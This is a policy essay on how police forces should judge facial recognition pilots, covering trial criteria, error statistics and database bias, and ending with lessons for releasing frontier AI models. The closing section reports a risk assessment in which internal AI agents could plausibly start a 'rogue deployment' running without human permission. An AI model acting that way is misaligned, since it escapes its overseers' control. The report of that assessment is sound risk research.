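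It takes a long time to find such faults through lawsuits. South Wales Police had completed about 50 deployments more than a year before it lost in court. Thompson waited 26 months from his stop to the judgment, which did not rule on the stop because he had settled that part of the claim. A force can run much the same check in an afternoon before a pilot starts. It should give only its published documents to a lawyer who has not worked on the project, and ask whether the force may put a particular person on a watchlist, whether it may park the van in a particular street, and who has tested the software for bias. The force should not start the pilot until the lawyer can answer these questions from the documents.

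### The law the government has promised

The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the law will give the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, and will cover facial recognition and similar technologies. A single independent body will take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. At present the commissioner responsible for the surveillance camera code can encourage forces to follow it but cannot enforce it.

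Two of the proposals address faults that *Bridges* exposed. The Home Office says forces will have to use technology that has undergone rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. Because the results of such tests depend on the threshold and the length of the watchlist, the new code of practice will need to set both.

The other proposal would allow live facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area. This test is weaker than the example the Court of Appeal gave in 2020, which required reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be present. With more than 15,000 names on a typical London list, someone on it could be on almost any busy street. The test would restrict the police much more if they had to apply it to each name.

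In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), issued on 17 November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. He asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, before Parliament. Until it becomes law, each force will keep working under its own policy and the existing national guidance. Webster reported that the recent deployments he had observed differed between forces.

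## Deciding whether to expand, pause or stop

Until the promised law takes effect, each police force decides for itself whether its trial has succeeded. Fussey and Murray, the University of Essex researchers who observed the Metropolitan Police trials, found that the force had little to base that decision on. It had a method for measuring how the software performed in the street, but the researchers could find no clear plan for studying whether facial recognition was useful to the police, which the force also wanted to know.

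The Metropolitan Police was also arresting people while it tested the technology. German police at Südkreuz had put only volunteers on the watchlist, and US trials had tested the software in live conditions without a police response. The researchers could not tell whether the force had considered either method. Combining research with policing also changes how officers interpret behaviour. Someone who avoids the cameras is declining to take part in a study, as any research subject may, but an officer may find this suspicious.

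The force had defended the trials by pointing to the wanted offenders they found. But almost any deployment with a long enough watchlist will find somebody, so the trials could hardly have failed by that standard. Fussey and Murray put part of the blame on the government, because there were no agreed national standards for such trials and the force's evaluation team had to make policy as well as do the science. Six months after their report, the force announced that it would move to operational use.

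A trial needs a set date for deciding whether to expand, continue, pause or stop. Before the cameras go on, the force should write down the question it wants answered, phrased so that the answer could be no, and the results that would count as passing and failing, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. It also needs a baseline estimate of what would have happened without the trial. Somebody who does not run the system should judge the results, because officers who have spent months on a project usually want it to continue.

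### From Croydon to the West End

The Metropolitan Police's pilot of lamppost cameras in Croydon began with a testable question. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the force's work on facial recognition, said it would explore running the cameras remotely and more efficiently than from a van. In January 2026, the force's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reported that officers were finding wanted people in less than half the time it took with vans.

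The final results, which the Metropolitan Police published in May, were also good. In 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes. One of those arrested was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. The software raised one false alert, which led to a brief stop. These figures show that cameras on lampposts can do the same job as cameras on a van, but finding out whether they are cheaper would require counting the hours worked by the officers on the street and the staff watching the feeds.

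The force also credited the pilot with reducing crime. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same six months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls were 21 per cent lower. Neither announcement mentions a comparison area, so the published figures only show how crime changed in Croydon.

In January the Metropolitan Police said it had no plans to extend the pilot to other areas and promised an evaluation in the coming months. In May it said the Croydon cameras would stay in use. In June it announced static cameras for the West End and Soho by December and a faster rollout across London from 2027. It justified this by citing the Croydon arrests, the fall in crime and its court victory in April, but did not cite the promised evaluation. In July the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, appeared to confirm that Oxford Street would get cameras too, according to Jaffer.

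The chief executive of the New West End Company, a business group, called the West End plan a "pilot scheme" in the same announcement. If the plan is a pilot, the force should say what results would lead it to end the plan.

### What a fall of 10.5 per cent can support

The cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, judging by the number of arrests and the time between them. They were off about 98 per cent of the time, so any effect on crime must have come mostly from taking offenders off the street or from people staying away even when the cameras were off. Both are plausible. The force says that 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests were committed in Croydon.

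Crime in Croydon may also have fallen for other reasons, such as a general fall in crime. If crime fell by 9 per cent in similar town centres without cameras, the pilot could account for a reduction of about 1.5 percentage points. If it rose by 3 per cent in those places, the pilot could account for a reduction of 13.5 points. The force also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places picked when their crime is unusually high tend to improve afterwards even if nobody does anything.

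The baseline year probably included facial recognition as well. Deployments in Croydon had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, with only a little over 100 in the first three months of the pilot, so officers had made well over 100 arrests there using vans before October 2025. If some of those fell in the previous winter, the 10.5 per cent figure compares heavier use of facial recognition with lighter use and could understate any real effect.

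Some of the fall may also be due to chance, and the force published percentages without the number of crimes needed to judge how much. Suppose there were 1,000 crimes in the first winter and 895 in the second. By ordinary counting statistics, the underlying fall could be anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent. If offences against women and girls fell from 100 to 79, the underlying change could be anywhere from a 41 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The real ranges would be wider because one offender often commits several crimes.

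The British Transport Police's experience is the best reason for caution. Crime also fell during its facial recognition operations, although the cameras had not correctly identified anyone. The force attributed the fall to wider police activity and the presence of more officers. Croydon also had extra officers during its deployments. In Essex, according to Big Brother Watch, a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after facial recognition deployments.

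The Croydon figure is therefore a reason to run a proper test, but it does not show how many crimes the cameras prevented. The planned expansion would make such a test easy to run. The force could list the areas that qualify for cameras, pair those with similar crime rates, and randomly choose which area in each pair gets cameras first. The areas still waiting would serve as the comparison. The force cannot equip every area at once anyway, so the test would delay cameras in few areas.

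### No correct matches on the railway

Chief Superintendent Chris Casey, the senior officer responsible for the British Transport Police trial, made a prediction that the trial could test. Before it began, he said the force was confident of achieving results similar to those of other forces, according to Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations*.

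The trial began in February 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that by June the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations, with no correct alerts and one false one. In Croydon, officers made one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed. At that rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 120 arrests.

On 10 August, British Transport Police extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, starting with Victoria the next day (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests resulting from the technology.

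The force told Jaffer that it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people. Its watchlist covered only serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Officers made 13 other arrests during the operations, and the force rightly left these out of its results for the technology.

The trial may have found nobody because the threshold was too high, because the people on a short list did not walk past, or because the cameras do not work well in stations. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a seeded test, with volunteers on the list walking past the cameras, could have distinguished them within days. If the software recognised volunteers on 85 per cent of their passes, the force would know to review its list, whereas a rate of 20 per cent would mean it needed to move the cameras or lower the threshold. Moving the trial to new stations changes the conditions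 but does not explain the first result.

The trial produced no correct matches in 330,000 faces. There is still a case for extending it to Underground stations, because it was meant to show how the technology performs on the railway and they are a different setting. But it is hard to say what result would have justified stopping if this one did not.

### Why Essex Police paused and resumed

Essex Police last used its live facial recognition cameras on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an audit of the force. The ICO says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had already stopped after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, so the audit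 did not cause the pause. Wilding and Booth attributed the decision to the differences between ethnic groups in the Cambridge street test.

The audit said the force must reduce those risks before deploying again. According to Big Brother Watch, by 20 March the force had revised its policies and updated its software, and was set to resume. The force published a new version of its policy on 2 April and was using the cameras again that month.

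This is the only pilot in this section that a force halted because of what it learned about the software. The evidence came from a seeded test, not from arrest figures.

The timing of the pause is harder to judge. The Cambridge team ran its test in February 2025 and the force kept scanning for six more months, but it may not have had the results until the summer. A force that pauses should publish the date it received the evidence and the date it stopped, so that others can see how long it took to act.

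The force also had no clear standard for restarting. An obvious one would have been a smaller gap between ethnic groups in a repeat of the Cambridge test, using the updated software and the same cameras. The force resumed before anyone had explained why the Cambridge and National Physical Laboratory results differed. The officer who authorises the force's deployments also wrote its equality impact assessment.

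### A target met at Holyhead

Unlike most of the other trials, the Home Office's immigration trial at the port of Holyhead had a numerical target. South Wales Police and Greater Manchester Police ran it, aiming for a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*.

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a log that also covers a return visit in February 2026, records 10,264 faces and no false alerts. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the underlying rate of false alerts is below about one in 3,400 faces, so the trial met its target. But a system that never raised an alert would also have met it, so the trial needed a second target, such as a minimum share of volunteers the system had to recognise.

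The cameras raised two alerts in November, both correct, and officers made one arrest. The February log covers ten sessions, none longer than 11 minutes, with no alerts, yet it lists an intervention and an arrest in two of them. Either officers caught those people by other means or somebody filled in the log wrongly. Whoever judges the trial has to find out which, because the arrests are the main evidence that it was useful.

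### Western Australia turned the cameras off

Police in Western Australia made 100 deployments at 43 locations and scanned 1,380,882 faces in a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, according to the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The software raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, and police made 122 arrests. Half of the alerts (146) were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. Many of these people may have been doing nothing wrong, so the police needed to decide beforehand whether to count such conversations as successes.

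The arrest rate fell after the first week. In that week, police made 19 arrests from about 130,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. That is one arrest for every 6,800 faces, compared with one for every 11,300 over the whole trial and one for every 75,000 at the Perth Royal Show. Police planning a rollout from the first week's figures would have expected far too many arrests.

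In September, with more than five weeks of the trial left, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, praised it as a success and pointed to its deterrent effect, according to 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026). The trial was badly suited to measuring deterrence because it visited each location only two or three times on average. RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) fairly points out that counts of scans and arrests give an incomplete picture of the trial.

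The state government says it will judge the trial against "set performance measures", but its public account of the trial does not list them. The evaluation will be internal, and the state's privacy regulator had no part in designing the trial.

Even so, the police got one important thing right by stopping use of the cameras before starting the evaluation, so someone has to decide to turn them back on. By contrast, a New Zealand supermarket group kept its facial recognition system running in its 25 trial stores while the trial was independently assessed, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*.

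### The handheld trial in London

The public first heard of the Metropolitan Police's plan to trial handheld facial recognition on 26 February 2026, when Khan confirmed it under questioning from Garbett. The force's website still said that it did not use the technology, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The six-month trial was to use about 100 devices and cost around £763,000. Big Brother Watch reported that 100 officers were using the app on London's streets by 20 November, and objected that it lets police scan people's faces without their consent.

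Khan justified the trial by saying that officers could check who somebody was on the spot instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station, according to Computer Weekly. The force could easily test this by giving the app to a randomly chosen half of the officers who volunteer for it, then counting how many people each group takes to a station just to establish their identity.

The evaluation should also count the scans. If officers use the app to check many people they would otherwise have left alone, the trial could reduce trips to the station and still increase the number of people who have to prove who they are. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police claim success with facial recognition app trial* reports 11 arrests and five cases in which officers protected a vulnerable person during an earlier handheld trial in South Wales. These figures don't show what officers would have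 done without the app.

The trial should end around May 2027. Other forces are already adopting similar apps, so its results may come too late to influence them.

### Learning by use

The police have a serious argument for testing facial recognition on the street. No laboratory test could have shown South Wales Police how its cameras would perform in a rugby crowd. Fussey and Murray, despite their criticism, note that the surveillance camera and biometrics commissioners of the time both stressed the importance of trying out new technologies. Delaying deployment can also harm people. In February 2026 the Croydon cameras flagged a registered sex offender, and officers found that he was in contact with a child under 16.

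Metropolitan Police Commissioner Mark Rowley argues that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). He also cites support from about 80 per cent of Londoners. Another poll, which a facial verification company commissioned, found that 70 per cent supported some police use, but more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Because this support is conditional, it is more important that the police can show the benefit.

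Critics reply that the police rarely finish learning before they expand. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that forces had been treating the public like "guinea pigs" for more than a decade. In June, campaigners urged the Metropolitan Police to halt its static cameras until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

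The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West' with inadequate safeguards* reports that a comparative study found that trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice had failed to show clear benefits. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* quotes the researchers' fear that, without such evidence, trials would be "little more than 'show trials'" that legitimise the technology.

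Critics are right that expansion followed both the good results in Croydon and the railway trial, which produced no correct match. That does not prove either decision was wrong, and Croydon's arrests are a strong argument for continuing there. But a force that expands after both good and poor results has not shown that the trial affected its decision.

The disagreement is partly about whether the cameras should stay on when a trial ends and nobody has made a decision. If they stay on, officers get used to them, the force budgets for them, and those who want to stop have to make the case, whereas switching them off, as in Western Australia, leaves that to those who want to continue. A force loses some arrests while the cameras are off, so it should set a short evaluation period in advance.

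### Criteria that outsiders could have checked

The criteria below are suggestions, and a force could reasonably choose other numbers if it published them before starting. The railway figure shows how to set a criterion for stopping. Suppose the force decides that the system must find at least one wanted person per 100,000 faces to be worth running. If the system finds nobody in 300,000 faces, the force can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that minimum, and it should stop. The British Transport Police passed that point by June.

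| Pilot | Compare with | Expand if | Pause or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon | Vans on the same street, and matched town centres without cameras | Arrests per officer hour at least match the vans'; claim a fall in crime only if it exceeds the fall elsewhere | Arrests per officer hour fall well below the vans' |
| British Transport Police | Volunteers walking through the same stations | At least 80 per cent of volunteer passes recognised, and one confirmed match per 100,000 faces | No confirmed match in 300,000 faces |
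| Essex restart | The Cambridge test, repeated with the new software | Recognition improves and the gap between ethnic groups closes | Either result is no better than before |
| Holyhead | People found by ordinary checks on the same sailings | The false alert target is met, and the cameras find people whom the checks miss | The cameras add nobody over an agreed number of sailings |
| Western Australia | Similar locations without the van | Results meet measures published before 22 June | No independent evaluator has reported by a fixed date |
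| Handheld app | Officers without the app, chosen by lot | Fewer people taken to a station only to establish identity | Identity checks rise sharply with no fall in those trips |

The force running a pilot can collect all of these figures, but it should not assess them itself. The National Physical Laboratory could assess the accuracy tests and a university the crime comparisons, with both free to publish whatever they find.

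## Monitoring after the pilot ends

When a pilot ends, its evaluators leave, and the force's own records become the main evidence of how the system behaves. Most of those records document individual deployments and are much less useful for noticing that the system has got worse.

### What the guidance asks forces to measure

Besides the TPIR and the FPIR, the College of Policing asks forces to measure recognition time, the average delay between a person on the watchlist passing the camera and the software raising an alert. Measuring it would have revealed the 90-second delays at the Champions League final. A force can calculate it from the time stamps on its alerts and video.

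Measuring the TPIR requires a seeded test, and the College's page on metrics gives no interval for repeating it. A force could test once, when it buys the system, and quote the same figure for years.

### One record, line by line

*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, the Home Office's log of its immigration trial at Holyhead, is one of the fuller public records. Its entry for the morning of 28 November follows.

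| Entry | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Holyhead, 07:45 to 13:37 | Nearly six hours at the port |
| Type: proactive | Little, since the log does not define the term |
| Cameras: 2 | Earlier that month the trial used one |
| Watchlist: 4,868 | One more than in the six other sessions that week |
| Threshold: 0.64 | Stricter than the 0.6 that Mansfield recommended as a minimum |
| Total alerts: 1 | One alert for 2,214 faces |
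| Positive alerts: 1; positive interventions: 1 | Somebody judged the match correct, and officers approached the person |
| Incorrect alerts: 0; incorrect interventions: 0 | No recorded mistakes |
| Arrests/disposals: 1 | The column combines arrests with other outcomes |
| Faces seen: 2,214 | About six a minute, possibly counting some people twice |
| Incorrect alert rate: 0 | The true rate is probably below one in 740 |

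The extra name on the watchlist may be a typing error in the total, or somebody may have added one person for that session and removed them afterwards. If the cameras found that person, officers may already have expected them to be there, and the match would be weaker evidence for scanning everybody else.

The last line does not show that the system met the College's guideline of one false alert in 1,000, because showing that would take about 3,000 faces without a false alert. The log also leaves out the TPIR, the recognition time and the software version. Its page is marked as updated on 9 January 2026 but lists ten entries from late February, so a reader cannot tell when staff last changed it.

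Hertfordshire Police publishes less. Its table covers four deployments between December 2025 and May 2026, with the place, time, watchlist length, alerts and faces seen. The force scanned about 140,000 faces and got one alert. The table has no column for the threshold or for whether that alert was correct.

One alert from Hertfordshire's 140,000 faces is surprisingly few. At the rate Essex Police recorded between April and July 2026, adjusted for Hertfordshire's shorter watchlists, that many faces would have produced about 30 alerts. Hertfordshire may have been stricter about whom it put on its watchlists, set a very high match threshold, or missed most of the wanted people who walked past. The published record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

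The force's web page also quotes the National Physical Laboratory's false positive rate as less than one in 10,000 for a list of 10,000 names. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory's figure was about one in 6,000. A higher threshold might justify Hertfordshire's number, but the page does not give a threshold.

### A limit too loose to give warning

South Wales Police's trial limit and the College's later guideline both allow up to one false alert per 1,000 faces. That is up to 100 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000, and up to 8,600 across the 8.6 million faces that forces scanned in 2025.

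The cap made some sense when police trials were producing about one false alert per 1,000 passes, but it is of little use for monitoring now. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in about 3.3 million faces in 2024–25, and the cap would have allowed 3,300. The force's error rate could become a hundred times worse and still be well within the limit.

A force should set its warning level close to its normal performance. At London's rate, a crowd of 100,000 produces 0.3 false alerts on average, and three or more would occur by chance in only about one in 280 such crowds. If there are three, the force should therefore check the settings, the cameras and the watchlist photographs. Essex Police did roughly this in August 2025, when it changed its settings after three false alerts in nine days.

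Forces also need to set a minimum expected number of alerts, because a sudden fall may mean that a camera has slipped out of focus or an update has changed the scores. The false alert rate will look excellent during such a fault, so it will not reveal the problem.

### What the records leave out

A deployment log omits the people the software missed and the make-up of the crowd, the missing denominator that makes group comparisons so difficult.

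Small numbers also make the comparisons harder. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Metropolitan Police reported that eight of its ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, but said the imbalance was not statistically significant and promised to keep it under "careful review". With about ten false alerts a year, one force could review the figures for a long time without establishing whether the imbalance was due to chance. Forces could get an answer sooner by pooling their false alerts, if they all recorded ethnicity in the same way. At London's error rate, the faces scanned nationally in 2025 would have produced about 26 false alerts.

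A log built from alerts omits stops that officers make without one. Hertfordshire Police tells the public that people may lawfully avoid the cameras or cover their faces, except where a special order bans face coverings, but that an officer may still intervene if somebody's behaviour looks suspicious. An officer might find it suspicious that a man turned round when he saw the van, and stop him. Forces could capture such stops by asking officers to note on the ordinary stop record whether cameras were running nearby.

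A log of correct alerts also doesn't show whether the stops were useful. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office. The other 79 stops count as successes in such a log. These checks may be worthwhile, but judging them requires knowing how long the stops lasted and what the officers learned.

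The logs also don't record people who stay away. Hertfordshire normally announces its deployments seven days ahead, which is fair to the public but also lets anyone plan around them. If someone skips a shopping trip or a protest because of the cameras, the only sign is a slightly smaller crowd. A force could compare footfall on days with and without the van, and survey residents to ask whether they have changed their plans.

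### Audits and inspections

The ICO has done the most systematic outside checks. It can audit a force by agreement or compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes an audit by agreement that gave its highest rating to South Wales's live use and to both forces' retrospective use. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They made six recommendations on live use and 11 on retrospective use. The weaknesses they highlighted were mostly in paperwork, such as inconsistent retention periods and poor version control.

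The audit's stated scope included fairness and accuracy, but none of its methods measured an error rate. The ICO cautioned that the ratings might not be comprehensive and warned against using the report to compare forces. Computer Weekly criticised the published summary for giving little detail about the recommendations.

Later ICO audits examined live use in Essex, where the force had already paused it, and retrospective searches in Leicestershire. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports the conclusions the ICO published in August 2026 from audits of five forces. Compliance was inconsistent, and the ICO made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Some forces needed clearer senior responsibility, better training and better records of where images came from. The ICO also wanted them to check their systems for accuracy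 and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO recommends routine bias testing for every force, covering the watchlist as well as the software.

Several other bodies share the oversight.

| Body | Main power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Audits forces and can order them to stop unlawful use of personal data | Covers data protection, and depends partly on what forces disclose |
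| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Reviews compliance with the surveillance camera code | Cannot enforce the code |
| HMICFRS, the police inspectorate | Inspects forces and publishes recommendations | Cannot order a chief constable to follow them |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Enforces equality law and can intervene in court cases | Acts on selected cases |
| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner | Oversees police use of biometrics in Scotland | Police there use only retrospective searches |

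The government's planned watchdog would take over some of these roles and could seek injunctions. Until then, no single body is responsible for collecting every force's test results and acting on them. The history of the national police database shows what can happen without one.

### The bias in the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds intelligence from forces across the UK. Since 2013 officers have been able to use facial recognition to search its custody photographs, which now number about 19 million, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Liberty Investigates found that annual searches rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, and POST puts the total for 2024 at 252,798.

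Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the database received a newer algorithm from the German company Cognitec in 2021. They write that Home Office tests the following year found that it returned seven times as many correct matches, with more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned an independent test in winter 2023.

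The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a test that reused the volunteers' photographs and the custody images from the laboratory's 2022 street test. The software ranked the correct picture first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the gallery contained another picture of the volunteer. The table gives the share of wrong matches in another 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery.

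| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Correct person found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false match rates were 0.04 per cent for White people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Black women accounted for nearly all of the false matches among Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software still missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of White volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers.

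A false match is usually someone in the database of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory estimated who would be the top wrong candidate, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. Black women made up 9 per cent of those candidates but about 1 per cent of arrests, while white men made up 29 per cent of the candidates and 69 per cent of arrests.

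The laboratory also notes that the mix of people the police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. Its test gallery held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real database, which is also around a hundred times larger. The exact percentages will therefore differ in real use, but the test design is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office's summary puts the chance of finding the right person at over 99 per cent "at the operational setting", and in the laboratory's table the chance is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the summary refers to those results, the police have been using a threshold in the range where the differences between groups are large.

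### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

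The forces had reason for concern, because CCTV stills are much worse than the laboratory's photographs. A strict threshold would lose more genuine matches than the table shows. At the 2024 average of about 21,000 searches a month, the change reduced the monthly number of searches that produced a lead by nearly 9,000.

A lead is only a face that looks similar, and the reported figures do not show how many of the leads lost at the higher threshold were correct. That number should have decided the argument. The police could have rerun a sample of old searches at both thresholds and counted how many of the extra candidates were eventually confirmed by investigators. If one in three was right, there would have been a case for the lower threshold with stronger checks, but if it was one in 100, officers were losing very little.

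Pete Fussey, who led the evaluation of the London trials, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding people's rights.

The public learned of the problem on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report, 15 months after the police chiefs were briefed. In the meantime the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complains that nobody told it until the previous week, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO had published a favourable audit of South Wales and Gwent that August, but the audit summary does not make clear which retrospective system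 the auditors examined. South Wales Police ran 1,727 searches of the database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

### What has happened since

The Home Office's main defence was that trained staff and then an investigator review every possible match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, never as evidence. Police bodies reissued the training and guidance. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

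The police inspectorate examined that human check at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. Some acted without enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. Staff also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors did not find that such failures were common, but the human check was the safeguard that was supposed to make the bias tolerable.

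They also found custody images that forces should have deleted. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, estimated that the database held "probably several million" unlawfully kept images, Computer Weekly reported.

The replacement algorithm has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought an algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups, and expected it to be in use during 2026. In November 2026 the department said forces could roll it out from 2027. The database's existing software dates from 2020, and Cognitec had already moved from version 5.5 to 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

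### When to test again

The Metropolitan Police reviews its live facial recognition policy documents every year. That is often enough for documents, but a system can change overnight. The triggers below are suggestions based on faults that British forces have already encountered.

| Change | What may have gone wrong | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated algorithm | The same threshold now gives different errors, and different groups may bear them | Replay stored footage through both versions at several thresholds and compare groups |
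| Lower threshold | False alerts rise unevenly across groups | Replay footage at the new setting, with a long enough list to produce errors |
| Higher threshold or stricter image settings | More misses, which the log will not show | Seeded test on the street |
| New camera, mounting or type of site | Smaller faces, worse angles or poor light | Seeded test at that site, including after dark |
| Longer watchlist or new source of photographs | More false alerts and more lambs | Replay footage against the new list |
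| New purpose | The original reasons for scanning may no longer apply | Fresh legal and equality assessments, and a test with the kind of people the cameras will now scan |

A change of purpose is the easiest change to overlook because the van and the software stay the same. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes separate rules for immigration officers that cover watchlists and accuracy. They need their own rules because passengers at a port and a list of deported people differ from shoppers on a London street and a list of local suspects. A force that starts using a crime watchlist at protests has also changed the purpose of the system, even if its error rates stay the same.

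If every software update required 400 volunteers and a summer of filming, forces would probably put updates off, leaving the public with older and often less accurate software. Testing updates on the laboratory's stored material avoids most of that work, and its volunteers agreed to such reuse. The photographs are too clear to represent CCTV images, so a test for retrospective searches should also include blurred and badly lit images of the same people. A force can reserve seeded tests on the street for changes to cameras, sites and settings, and repeat one at least once a year even if nothing has changed.

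Testing alone would not have been enough to protect people in the database, because someone also has to act on a bad result. The Home Office had evidence of uneven errors in 2022 and clear results by September 2024. Before the test, the force should decide which setting it will fall back on if the system fails it. After the test, the force should send the results to the ICO within a fixed period, perhaps 28 days. Users who want to reverse the safer setting should have to publish their evidence first.

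## What carries over to the release of frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, also have to decide when a system that did well in testing is ready for more people. They too release systems in steps and learn some things only from real use. Police experience with facial recognition is most useful to them for learning how to count rare events. Lessons about the technology itself carry over less well, because a face-matching program does one job, while a frontier model will attempt almost anything a user types.

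### How companies release a model now

A company's own staff are the first to use a new model, often long before customers do. Much of their work now involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust. Monitoring that starts on launch day therefore starts too late to cover internal use.

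The next step is restricted access. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in their own software. In June it announced that about 150 more, from more than 15 countries, would join once each had met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic chose organisations whose software so many people depend on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It did not offer the model to everyone because it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and it knew of no other company that had.

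According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 goes only to security teams and life scientists that the company has vetted. On one benchmark of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. This gap is a rough measure of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate researchers, at least on that benchmark.

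Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that anyone can run it on their own computers.

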